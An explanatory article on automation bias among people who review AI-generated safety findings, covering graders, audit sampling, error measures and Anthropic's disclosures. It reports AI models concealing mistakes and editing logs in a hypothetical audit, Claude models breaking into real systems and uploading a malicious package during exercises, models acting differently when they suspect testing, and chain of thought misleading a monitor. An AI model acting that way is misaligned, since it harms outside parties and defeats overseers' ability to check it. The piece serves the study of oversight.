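# Automation bias among human reviewers of AI-generated safety findings

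## What are reviewers of AI-generated safety findings asked to do, and what is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. The idea comes from research on aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with automated aids. It now matters for AI safety because developers use AI systems to test other AI systems before release, and people then check the results and take responsibility for them. Anthropic, for instance, has used a testing tool called Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Both limits affect a reviewer who has an afternoon to check several hundred machine-written verdicts.

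A *safety finding* is a statement by an AI system about a model's behaviour or risk. A finding that something is wrong is a *flag*, and a finding that nothing is wrong is a *clearance*. A *sign-off* is a person's recorded acceptance of a finding that others then rely on.

### One finding, from test scenario to safety report

A hypothetical case shows what the job involves. A developer is about to release a model that works as an office assistant, reading files, editing spreadsheets and sending email. The safety team wants to know whether the model hides its mistakes from users. A researcher writes 100 short scenarios, including one in which the assistant accidentally overwrites a supplier's payment record, to test whether it tells the user. An *auditing agent*, which is an AI system that probes another model over many steps and reports what it found, turns each scenario into a simulated workplace.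 It plays the user, makes up the files, and holds four separate conversations with the model for each scenario, producing 400 transcripts.

At this point a person with enough time could see everything the model did in the tests, but not what it would have done in situations nobody thought to write down. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) encountered this gap in *AuditBench*, where they trained 56 models to have hidden bad habits and set an AI investigator to find them. Petri's default scenarios were of limited help, which the researchers attributed to the scenarios' narrow focus, largely on opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

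Next an *AI grader*, a model that scores another model's output or behaviour against written criteria, gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10 for concealment and a short written reason. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version of the tool that grew out of Anthropic's work, has the same design. Each score comes with a justification that links to the specific messages it cites. The tool ships with more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, so a full run can produce over 6,000 scores. The full transcripts remain available, but the grader reduces a thirty-turn conversation to a number and a few sentences, and its citations lead readers to the messages it selected. Behaviour that the criteria do not cover has no effect on the score.

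Some transcripts get no score because the AI judge declines to rate them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two AI judges to rate the conduct of auditing agents. One judge declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about hacking or about chemical, biological and nuclear material, and the other declined nine. The researchers used whichever score they had and dropped any transcript with none. The invented case has only one grader, which declines to score 12 conversations set at a chemicals supplier.

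The auditing agent then collects the 388 available scores and writes a two-page summary. It reports that the model concealed a mistake in 6 of 388 conversations, all of them minor bookkeeping slips, and that the overall risk is low. It attaches 25 transcripts: the 20 with the highest scores and five drawn at random from the rest. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered in a similar way, running 106 scenarios on each model and keeping the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. They gave this material to an AI investigator, which could call up summaries or full transcripts. The investigator found the hidden habit slightly less often with this material than with ordinary chat access alone (30.9% of runs against 35.5%). We can only guess whether the same would be true of a human reader.

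The grader's score and the agent's summary may not count as two separate checks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge was able to inspect the underlying evidence.

Designers can try to limit how much such a filter misses. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses an automated judge's confidence to decide which responses a person reviews, while the designer sets the maximum share of unsafe responses that may go unreviewed. One of its test sets held 1,361 responses to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and human raters judged about 21% of the responses unsafe. A 10% limit would allow up to about 29 of those unsafe responses to go unreviewed. Two variants of the method slightly exceeded their limit on that test set.

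A human reviewer then receives the packet. The reviewer reads the summary first, because it is on top, then opens eight transcripts, six of them flagged and two from the five chosen at random, and signs. The other 375 conversations are still in the log, and the reviewer can open them. Anthropic advises users of Petri to combine the scores with careful reading of transcripts, but this advice does not specify how many to read.

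The safety report includes only one sentence about the audit, which says that automated audits with human review found that the model concealed errors in under 2% of conversations. Readers of the report see neither scores nor transcripts, and "human review" could mean that people checked eight conversations or all 400. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways a safety assessment can be too optimistic at this stage. Individual results may contain undetected systematic errors, or someone may combine the results badly, for example by treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a flaw.

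### Errors of commission and omission

Three of the conversations went wrong in ways that the reviewer did not catch.

In one case, the assistant deleted a duplicate invoice and told the user in message 9. The grader gave it an 8 for supposedly never mentioning the deletion, and cited messages 14 and 19. The reviewer read the two cited messages, found no mention of a deletion there, and accepted the flag. Accepting a wrong output from an automated system is called an *error of commission*.

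In the payment-record scenario, the assistant overwrote the record, restored an old copy and told the user that everything was up to date. The grader gave the transcript a 2 and wrote that the assistant had reported the problem honestly. This transcript was one of the five chosen at random for review. The reviewer opened it, saw the low score, skimmed the text and let the clearance stand. This is also an error of commission because the reviewer accepted a wrong verdict, even though the result is a missed problem.

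The reviewer never saw the worst conversation, in which the assistant at the chemicals supplier broke a backup and then edited the log to hide this. The grader had declined to score that conversation, so it was in neither the summary nor the attachments. The only clue was a total of 388 where there should have been 400. Missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out is an *error of omission*. It is arguable how far this one is the reviewer's fault, since they could have asked about the missing 12. If the summary had given only a percentage, even a careful reader of the packet could not have noticed the gap, and the fault would lie with the filter that left the conversation out.

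The terms "omission error" and "commission error" predate AI graders. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks and written scenarios, used the first for missing a problem that an automated aid failed to detect, and the second for following an aid's directive without verifying it. A cockpit aid that detects nothing usually stays silent, but an AI grader that detects nothing still writes a reason for its score, as fluently as it would for a flag. So much of what would be an omission error in a cockpit reaches a safety reviewer as a clearance to accept. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that such fluency reduces the effort people put into working out an alternative reading and makes uncritical acceptance more likely.

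### Bias and justified reliance

*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, which describes it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". But a good tool is meant to replace some of its user's own searching, so the definition needs some account of when that replacement is sensible.

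Suppose the team has compared the grader with careful human readings and knows that it is right on 97 of 100 transcripts of this kind, while a reviewer working alone is right on 90. A reviewer who overrules the grader whenever they disagree will make the findings worse, so accepting a routine verdict after a light check is *justified reliance*. It becomes automation bias when the reviewer has reason to check more carefully but doesn't, such as when the grader has no track record on a new type of scenario, or when a message in plain view contradicts the score.

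A tool can improve a person's overall performance and still bias them. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates worked a simulated flight display, some of them with an automated aid. Those students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. They handled 88.7 of 100 events correctly on average, against 83.7 for students without the aid. But they missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.2 for students without it. Safety teams and their work differ greatly from undergraduates using a joystick, so the effect sizes may not carry over, but the same pattern could occur there.

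The *correction rate* is the share of the AI's wrong findings that the human reviewer gets right. If the AI is right 97 times in 100, a reviewer who signs everything unread is also right 97 times in 100, but has a correction rate of zero. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI help corrected the AI's errors less often even when their overall accuracy rose. Deferring to the AI may be the best policy for any single finding, but the safety report presents the reviewer as a second check, and a reviewer who defers does not provide one, however good their reasons.

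### Why agreement proves little

*Independent judgement* is judgement that a person forms from the evidence, and whose errors do not simply repeat the AI's. A reviewer exercises it by reading all thirty turns and reaching a view before finding that the grader gave the same score. A reviewer who merely copied the score would leave the same record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that in experiments on AI advice generally, agreement with the AI does not show when the person was right or wrong, or how the advice influenced them.

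Perfect agreement between a human reviewer and an AI judge is therefore hard to interpret. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of chat assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the AI judge's decision in all 50 cases. In two of those cases, the judge's decisions had differed across three repeat runs, and the one that came up for review happened to be "pass". The paper calculates that agreement would have been 96% if "fail" had come up both times. That figure assumes the reviewer would still have said "pass", and automation bias is a reason to doubt this kind of assumption whenever the reviewer can see the judge's decision.

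Agreement is more informative when reviewers can't see the AI's verdict. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) showed people the conversation and the criteria for 30 audits, but not the AI judge's decision. When the two disagree, the human can be the one who is wrong. One judge looked for models that edit, create or delete files while answering a question, and the human agreed with it in 7 of 10 cases. The paper attributes the disagreements to the human, who had passed over edits that seemed immaterial, although the criteria made no exception for them. A team can also plant a *seeded error*, a finding it knows to be wrong, among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch it.

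### Neighbouring faults

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the outcomes by comparing a person's answer before and after the advice. Someone who starts out right can keep their answer when the advice is wrong, or abandon it, which is over-reliance. Someone who starts out wrong can accept correct advice or reject it, which Raees and Papangelis call under-reliance. A reviewer who rejects correct advice, perhaps out of irritation at earlier false alarms, removes a correct flag from the report. Raees and Papangelis trace some under-reliance to algorithm aversion, a tendency to see a system's advice as inferior. This classification requires an initial answer. A reviewer who starts with the summary never forms one, so nobody can tell afterwards which of these outcomes occurred.

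*Confirmation bias* is the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whatever the source of that belief. A reviewer who has worked on the office assistant for a year and thinks it honest may explain away a correct flag from the AI grader, whereas automation bias would push them to accept it. The two biases can also combine, as when a reviewer reads the grader's score of 8 and then looks for messages that support it.

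*Anchoring* is the tendency for a first figure or verdict to influence later judgement. A colleague's guess can cause it as well as an automated score, and it can affect reviewers who do check the evidence. A reviewer who has seen a score of 8 may read the whole transcript with care and still settle on 6, when they would otherwise have given it a 3. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists anchoring among the distortions in human feedback on AI output, along with the habit of ending a search at the first acceptable answer. In practice, these faults occur together. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, describes "uncalibrated reliance", in which the system's output anchors the clinician's judgement and the clinician defers to the system whenever they disagree. Sánchez presents this as one end of a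 continuum, not as an observed type of clinician.

### Complacency, deskilling and the passage of time

Ten months later the same reviewer opens three transcripts per packet instead of eight, because the grader has been right about nearly every one. But the developer has since trained a new model that conceals mistakes in ways the old criteria do not describe, and the grader's error rate has tripled. Three transcripts might be enough if the grader were still as accurate, but now the reviewer is complacent. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after a run of good performance. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention.

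*Deskilling* is losing, or never gaining, the ability to do a task unaided because a machine does it. Unlike a complacent reviewer, a deskilled one could not find the edited log even if given the raw transcript, and a new reviewer who has only worked from summaries may never have learned how. The only clinical evidence Sánchez reports for loss of unassisted skill is one before-and-after study of colonoscopy.

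Both raise the question of whether sign-off gets worse over time, as it might after a long run of correct verdicts. Another question is whether procedures can keep a reviewer's judgement independent, for instance by withholding the grader's score until the reviewer has written down their own. Few experiments have studied professional safety reviewers. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which other people check AI judgements of AI output, from records of people reviewing AI-written code, and from older research on pilots, clinicians and other experts. The 2010 review concluded from the older research that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, so an effective procedure will probably have to change what reviewers see and do, not just remind them to be careful.

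## Where do people check AI-produced safety findings today?

With each model release, Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities, behaviour and risks. These cards and the company's incident reports describe fairly clearly how AI systems run the tests and who decides on a release. They describe much less clearly how people read the transcripts between those two steps, which is where automation bias would arise.

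### The automated behavioural audit

The invented office-assistant test was a small version of what Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit. Anthropic calls the auditing agent the investigator and the AI grader the judge. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour. The investigator could write the target's standing instructions, invent user messages and tool results, write the start of the target's replies, and rewind a conversation to try something else. At ten minutes per session, one person would need 383 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to read the audit of one model.

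*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an earlier audit in which Anthropic researchers tested a broad search agent on models with implanted behaviours. The agent found 7 of the 10 behaviours but left people with many transcripts to review. A judge's scores reduce this work by showing people where to look, but they also draw attention away from transcripts with low scores.

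The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, describes a further layer of AI review, which cheema (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far the model privately treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the internal signs link this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

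If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, a human reviewer and an AI judge could both correctly find a transcript clean and still be wrong about how the model acts in ordinary use.

A card's summary includes very little of this detail. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summed up the audit as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with an Opus model. Readers can't tell from that phrase how many transcripts a person opened.

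### Who reviews what

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company reviews findings about dangerous capabilities. Three specialist teams test the model and summarise their findings in a report. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviews and critiques the report. Both documents then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decide which safety standard applies. The critics are independent in that they belong to a different team, but Anthropic's account does not specify whether they open transcripts or rerun tests. A critic who works only from the report could inherit its errors.

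Anthropic had set benchmark thresholds for ruling out that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees instead. None of the 16 thought the model could do that job. This kind of judgement has the advantage of not starting from an AI grader's score, but the panel was small and all of its members work for the developer.

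In the same card's section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had helped debug its own evaluation infrastructure. People who read transcripts cannot easily check this work. They can compare a score with a transcript, but a bug that stops a test from running, or drops some of its results, leaves no transcript to read. The disclosure is not evidence that the model tampered with anything.

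According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff an early version for widespread use, the first time it had done so. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. At ten minutes a transcript, 16 people reading around the clock could get through about 2,300 transcripts in a day. The review may well have used a smaller set, but a check that fast almost has to rely on scores, summaries or samples.

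People also choose the words that describe the overall risk. In April, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a rating taken from the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* supports this rating partly with the claim that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". Audit findings can therefore become a premise in an argument about catastrophic risk, several steps away from any transcript.

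The August report also has a section for Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Anthropic gave Claude a similar role in the alignment chapter of a system card. Here an AI system checks people's conclusions, rather than the reverse. It might catch slips that tired authors miss. But Claude is reviewing an assessment of Claude models and could share the blind spots of the Claude models that did the testing, so its agreement would be weaker evidence than an unrelated reviewer's.

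Anthropic tends to disclose little about how people review transcripts. In a September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, it used its auditing tool to measure biased reasoning. It ran 12 scenarios five times each for every model version, and an AI grader scored the results. Its note on the grader's accuracy reads, "Model grader scores seemed well calibrated upon human review of individual transcripts." Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts people reviewed, how often they agreed with the grader, or whether they saw its scores first. The reviewers may have scored the transcripts themselves, or they may have merely found the grader's scores reasonable.

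Outside testers add another set of human judgements. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, drafted its own summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, let Anthropic review and edit it, and approved the final version.

It is less clear how other organisations handle human review. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency, verifiability and reporting practices. Such a comparison can show what a developer published about human review, but not how carefully its reviewers worked. Anthropic's documents describe the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of Opus 4.6 and later of Claude Mythos 5, where it reported an incident of its own. They show that the institute produces findings, but not how its staff check any that AI systems produce.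 Anthropic's arrangements may not be typical of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the institute, and the gaps in its disclosure are not evidence that the others disclose more.

### The search that missed an incident

The September assessment is the most detailed case of people relying on AI output in this kind of work. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

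Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it believed Claude could have got online. It relied on an AI-run search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other exercises with internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR's outside investigation. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine after accidentally making its assigned target unreachable and trying unsuccessfully to abandon the task.

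Missing the fourth incident was an error of omission in the sense used for cockpit aids. Even a reviewer who carefully checked every incident the search reported would not have found it. It was found because people had to reassemble the transcripts for a different purpose.

Anthropic relied on AI output here, but that does not prove automation bias. The company blames volume and haste, and does not describe any reviewer who saw contrary evidence and accepted the search's result anyway. With 141,000 transcripts to search and victims to notify, using an AI search may have been sensible. It is harder to say whether the company should have checked the list of transcripts before publishing, because that depends on how long the check would have taken.

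Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team and many from training environments and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. A person reading full-time, at one minute per transcript, would need about 77 years to get through those 9.2 million. So people could do little more at this stage than design the filter and read the results.

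The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding them again is some evidence that the method works, but Anthropic already knew about them when it broadened the search. Reading a small sample of the cleared transcripts would also reveal little about rare misses.

The result also depends on the severity threshold. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have, and had worked around a token or a fee that restricted access to data. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe, so they do not contradict the September result of "no others", which did not mean that nothing else had gone wrong.

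### The withdrawn account of what Claude believed

Anthropic also retracted part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to operational failures, and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes as it works, which regularly described the real internet as simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and again explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly.

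In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Researchers later showed each tool output the model had received, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

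A second experiment reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, but with different evidence. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model's stated belief was evidently a poor guide to what it would do. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

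Careful reading might not have prevented the July mistake. The model's reasoning described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, so a careful reader would have seen this explanation hundreds of times. Anthropic changed its mind because of experiments that did not assume the model's explanation was true.

The same text misled an automated monitor. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. The company's first published interpretation and its monitor went wrong in a similar way, apparently because both gave weight to what the model had written about its situation. They would not have been independent checks even if neither influenced the other. Removing the chain of thought would not always help, though. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor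 would probably have caught nothing if the model had not described the harm it had done.

### AI graders in the reanalysis, and a warning that people discounted

The reanalysis used AI graders heavily, for instance to classify thousands of snippets of reasoning and answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic's researchers designed the graders and read flagged outputs, but they could not verify every output by hand, and the company accepts that some graders may be miscalibrated. Reading flagged outputs can expose false flags, but not cases that the graders wrongly cleared.

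For this reason Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. If a grader makes the same errors in both conditions, the difference in rates can still be informative. But an edit that changes how the model writes might also change how often the grader makes mistakes, which would make the comparison less reliable too.

Reviewing flagged transcripts can still reveal a good deal that the harm rate alone does not. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic reviewed the flagged transcripts and found that in every harmful run, the model had treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. This changes how one interprets the 82% figure, because the model was right that the situation was simulated.

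None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so the audit's reviewers had no transcript of one to read.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early training exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries and one without them. Its alignment evaluations showed a small regression in the version without the exercises, within the variation the company had seen between earlier runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In this case, people weighed a finding against other considerations and set it aside for a reason that looked sound at the time, rather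 than deferring to it.

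## How can one measure what a human check adds?

The most direct measure of what a human check adds is how often human reviewers catch a wrong score from the AI. To calculate it, a team has to know whether the AI and the human reviewer were each right about every finding. Anthropic did not report this figure in its note on its grader.

### Four measures

In the measures below, which are adapted from Shi and colleagues, A is the AI's verdict on a finding and H is the human's. Each verdict is either right or wrong. The vertical bar means "given that".

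- The *correction rate*, in this notation, is Pr(H right | A wrong).
- The *keep rate* is Pr(H right | A right), the share of the AI's correct findings that the human also gets right.
- The *repair share* is Pr(H right and A wrong), the share of all findings on which the human would repair an AI error.
- The *spoil share* is Pr(H wrong and A right), the share of all findings on which the human would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

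The repair share depends on the AI's error rate as well as the reviewer's correction rate. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors repairs 6% of findings if the AI is wrong on 10% of them, but only 0.6% if the AI is wrong on 1%.

Suppose an AI grader is right on 900 of 1,000 findings. One group of reviewers judges all 1,000 without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a similar group judges them with the verdicts on screen. These invented results show how the measures can move in different directions:

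| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Correct findings kept, out of 900 | 810 | 882 |
| Human accuracy | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 85.0% | 96.2% |
| Findings that both get wrong | 40 | 80 |

The second group is more accurate because it wrongly overturns 72 fewer correct findings (18 instead of 90) and makes only 40 fewer corrections. Human accuracy is an average of the keep rate and the correction rate, weighted by how often the AI is right and wrong. When the AI is right nine times in ten, a one-point rise in the keep rate offsets a nine-point fall in the correction rate. When the AI is right 97 times in 100, the same rise offsets a fall of about 32 points. So the better the AI, the less a reviewer's overall accuracy reflects their ability to catch its mistakes.

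How often the reviewer and the AI agree is an even less helpful measure. With yes-or-no verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so every AI error the reviewer fails to correct raises the agreement rate.

Whether the second group is better depends on what the team does with its answers. If the human verdict is final, showing the AI's verdict gives 902 correct findings instead of 870. If the team instead sends every disagreement between the human and the AI to an expert who always settles it correctly, hiding the AI's verdict gives 960 correct findings and showing it gives 920. However, hiding it leaves the expert with 150 disagreements to settle instead of 38.

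All four measures require someone to establish the right answer, which can be hard. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 model responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous and then reconciled their disagreements, but only 132 responses ended up with a clear label. The audit deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed, so ordinary transcripts should be easier to label. Even so, people may not agree on whether some findings contain an error to correct.

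### Why error rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose an AI misses 10% of problems and a human reviewer misses 30%. Together they will miss 3% only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss the problems that the AI missed than the others.

If an AI misses 100 of 1,000 real problems, a reviewer gets 300 wrong, and their errors are independent, 30 problems escape both. If the AI's misses are subtle and the reviewer catches only 40 of them, 60 problems, or 6%, escape both, and the reviewer's other 240 mistakes fall among the problems the AI caught. If seeing the AI's verdict reduces the reviewer's catches among the AI's misses to 20, 80 problems, or 8%, escape both. The reviewer's overall error rate can be 30% in all three cases, so knowing the two error rates isn't enough to tell which case applies. With error rates of 10% and 30%, the overlap can be anywhere from 0 to 100 problems. Shi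 and colleagues use "excess joint error" for the difference between the actual overlap and the overlap expected if the errors were independent. It is three percentage points in the second case and five in the third.

Even the 8% assumes that the team acts on a problem if either the AI or the reviewer flags it. If the reviewer can overrule the AI's correct flags, all 300 of the reviewer's errors go uncorrected.

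Adding reviewers may not help much if they share a weakness. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, studied quality control for labels that people and AI systems produce together. If reviewers each approve a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and their judgements are independent, each approval triples the odds that the label is correct, so five approvals turn even odds into 243 to 1. But if all five share a weakness, such as a preference for longer answers, they may all approve the same wrong label, and the later approvals add almost no evidence. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when reviewers share a lasting bias.

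Reviewers can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers, because the same instructions, interface or misleading feature of a transcript can influence them all. Hiding the AI's verdict therefore prevents copying, but does not guarantee that the human will make different errors from the AI.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish between asking someone to inspect an existing label and asking for a new one. Under some conditions, no number of inspections can distinguish a correct label from a wrong one favored by a shared bias, but a new label can. For a safety team, this is roughly the difference between asking "is a score of 2 reasonable?" and "what score would you give?" The practical gains were modest. Where shared bias made repeated inspection unreliable, their method cut the expected loss from errors and checking costs by an average of 4.65%, compared with a method that tracked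 correctness and bias separately.

### A worked example with 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a real violation. Its AI grader flags 90% of real violations (its *sensitivity*) and clears 97% of clean transcripts (its *specificity*).

| | Real violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |

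This grader is right on 96.9% of transcripts, but a grader that cleared every transcript would be right on 99%. It is still fairly good compared with the judges audited in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, where GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear items and Llama Guard, a model built for safety classification, matched it on 102. Those judges are older, though, and the audit favoured hard cases.

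Reviewers will naturally start with the 387 flags. Suppose they judge every one correctly. They remove 297 false flags, which corrects 97% of the grader's 307 errors and raises the accuracy of the findings from 96.9% to 99.9%. The other ten errors are missed violations, and all of them are still in the cleared pile. The correction rate is 100% for flags and zero for clearances, so a combined figure hides the gap that matters most for safety.

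The team checks a random sample of 200 of the 9,613 clearances for misses. Each of the ten misses has about a 2.1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of the sample containing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0208)^10, or about 19%.

A reviewer who recognises 70% of the misses they read will find at least one in about 14% of such checks, compared with about 6% for a reviewer who recognises 30%. If neither raises false alarms, both will agree with the grader on more than 99.9% of transcripts on average. Someone who signed all 200 without opening them would agree on 100%. This calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise misses equally well however rare they are, which is doubtful when nearly every transcript is clean.

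If even a perfect reviewer checks 200 clearances and finds no misses, the team can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1.5% of all clearances are misses, or about 144 transcripts. This is because the chance of drawing 200 clearances with no misses is about (1 − p)^200, where p is the fraction of all clearances that are misses, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. For the reviewer who recognises 30% of misses, the limit is about 5%, or about 480 transcripts.

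These limits are very loose compared with the ten misses that actually exist. With 144 misses and 90 violations caught, the grader's sensitivity would be only 38%. So even if a perfect reviewer checks 200 clearances and finds no misses, the grader could still be missing most violations. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses, a perfect reviewer would have to read about 2,500 clearances, which would take about 415 hours at ten minutes each.

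Even the loose limit holds only if the team draws the sample at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the labels establish on their own from what random sampling adds. On their own, 200 clean readings establish only that those 200 of the 9,613 clearances are clean. If the reviewer picks transcripts that look interesting or short, the team has no statistical basis for a claim about the other 9,413.

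A team can improve its chances of including a miss in its sample by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method for content platforms in which an automated risk score affects which items are sampled but is never used as the label. In the worked example, suppose that 1,000 of the clearances have borderline scores and that these include six of the ten misses. If the team draws 150 of its 200 transcripts from this group and 50 from the rest, the chance of including a miss rises from 19% to about 63%. But if the grader was confident in all ten misses, so that none has a borderline score, the chance drops to about 6%. The team also has to weight its results, because each sampled transcript represents about seven transcripts in the borderline group but about 172 in the rest.

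None of these samples would contain enough misses to estimate a correction rate, but planting errors can help. If a team plants 50 wrong clearances and one reviewer catches 35 while another catches 15, the 95% confidence intervals for their correction rates are about 56% to 81% and 19% to 44%. These intervals don't overlap, whereas the random check of 200 could hardly distinguish the two reviewers. The estimates apply to real misses only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot.

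### Correcting AI grades with human labels

Often a team only needs to estimate how common violations are, not to find each wrong grade. In the worked example, the grader flags 3.87% of transcripts, almost four times the true rate of 1%. Statistical methods can correct such an estimate using a smaller set of human labels, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two families of these methods.

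One family estimates the grader's error rates and works backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With violations as the thing to detect, it reads:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented grader, this gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%.

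Small mistakes in the grader's estimated error rates can change the answer a lot. If the team had estimated the specificity at 96.5% instead of 97%, the formula would give 0.4%, and at 97.5% it would give 1.6%. A team that measured specificity on 200 clean transcripts could easily be off by a full percentage point. Such mistakes have a much larger effect when the grader barely distinguishes violations from clean transcripts, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and this denominator, all with confidence intervals.

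The other family, which includes *prediction-powered inference*, measures the average gap between human and AI labels. The AI grader labels every transcript, and people label a random sample. If the grader flags 3.87% of the sample and people find violations in 1% of it, the gap is −2.87 points, and the team adds this to the grader's overall flag rate.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) develops a version of this approach to determine how many human reviews a team needs. Its estimator predicts the missing human ratings from the AI's grades, then uses the real human ratings to correct those predictions. It is "doubly robust", meaning the estimate is valid if either the prediction model or the assumed chance of human review is right. Since the team decides which items people review, it knows that chance exactly. The estimate is therefore valid even if the AI predicts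 human ratings badly, although the team will then save little work.

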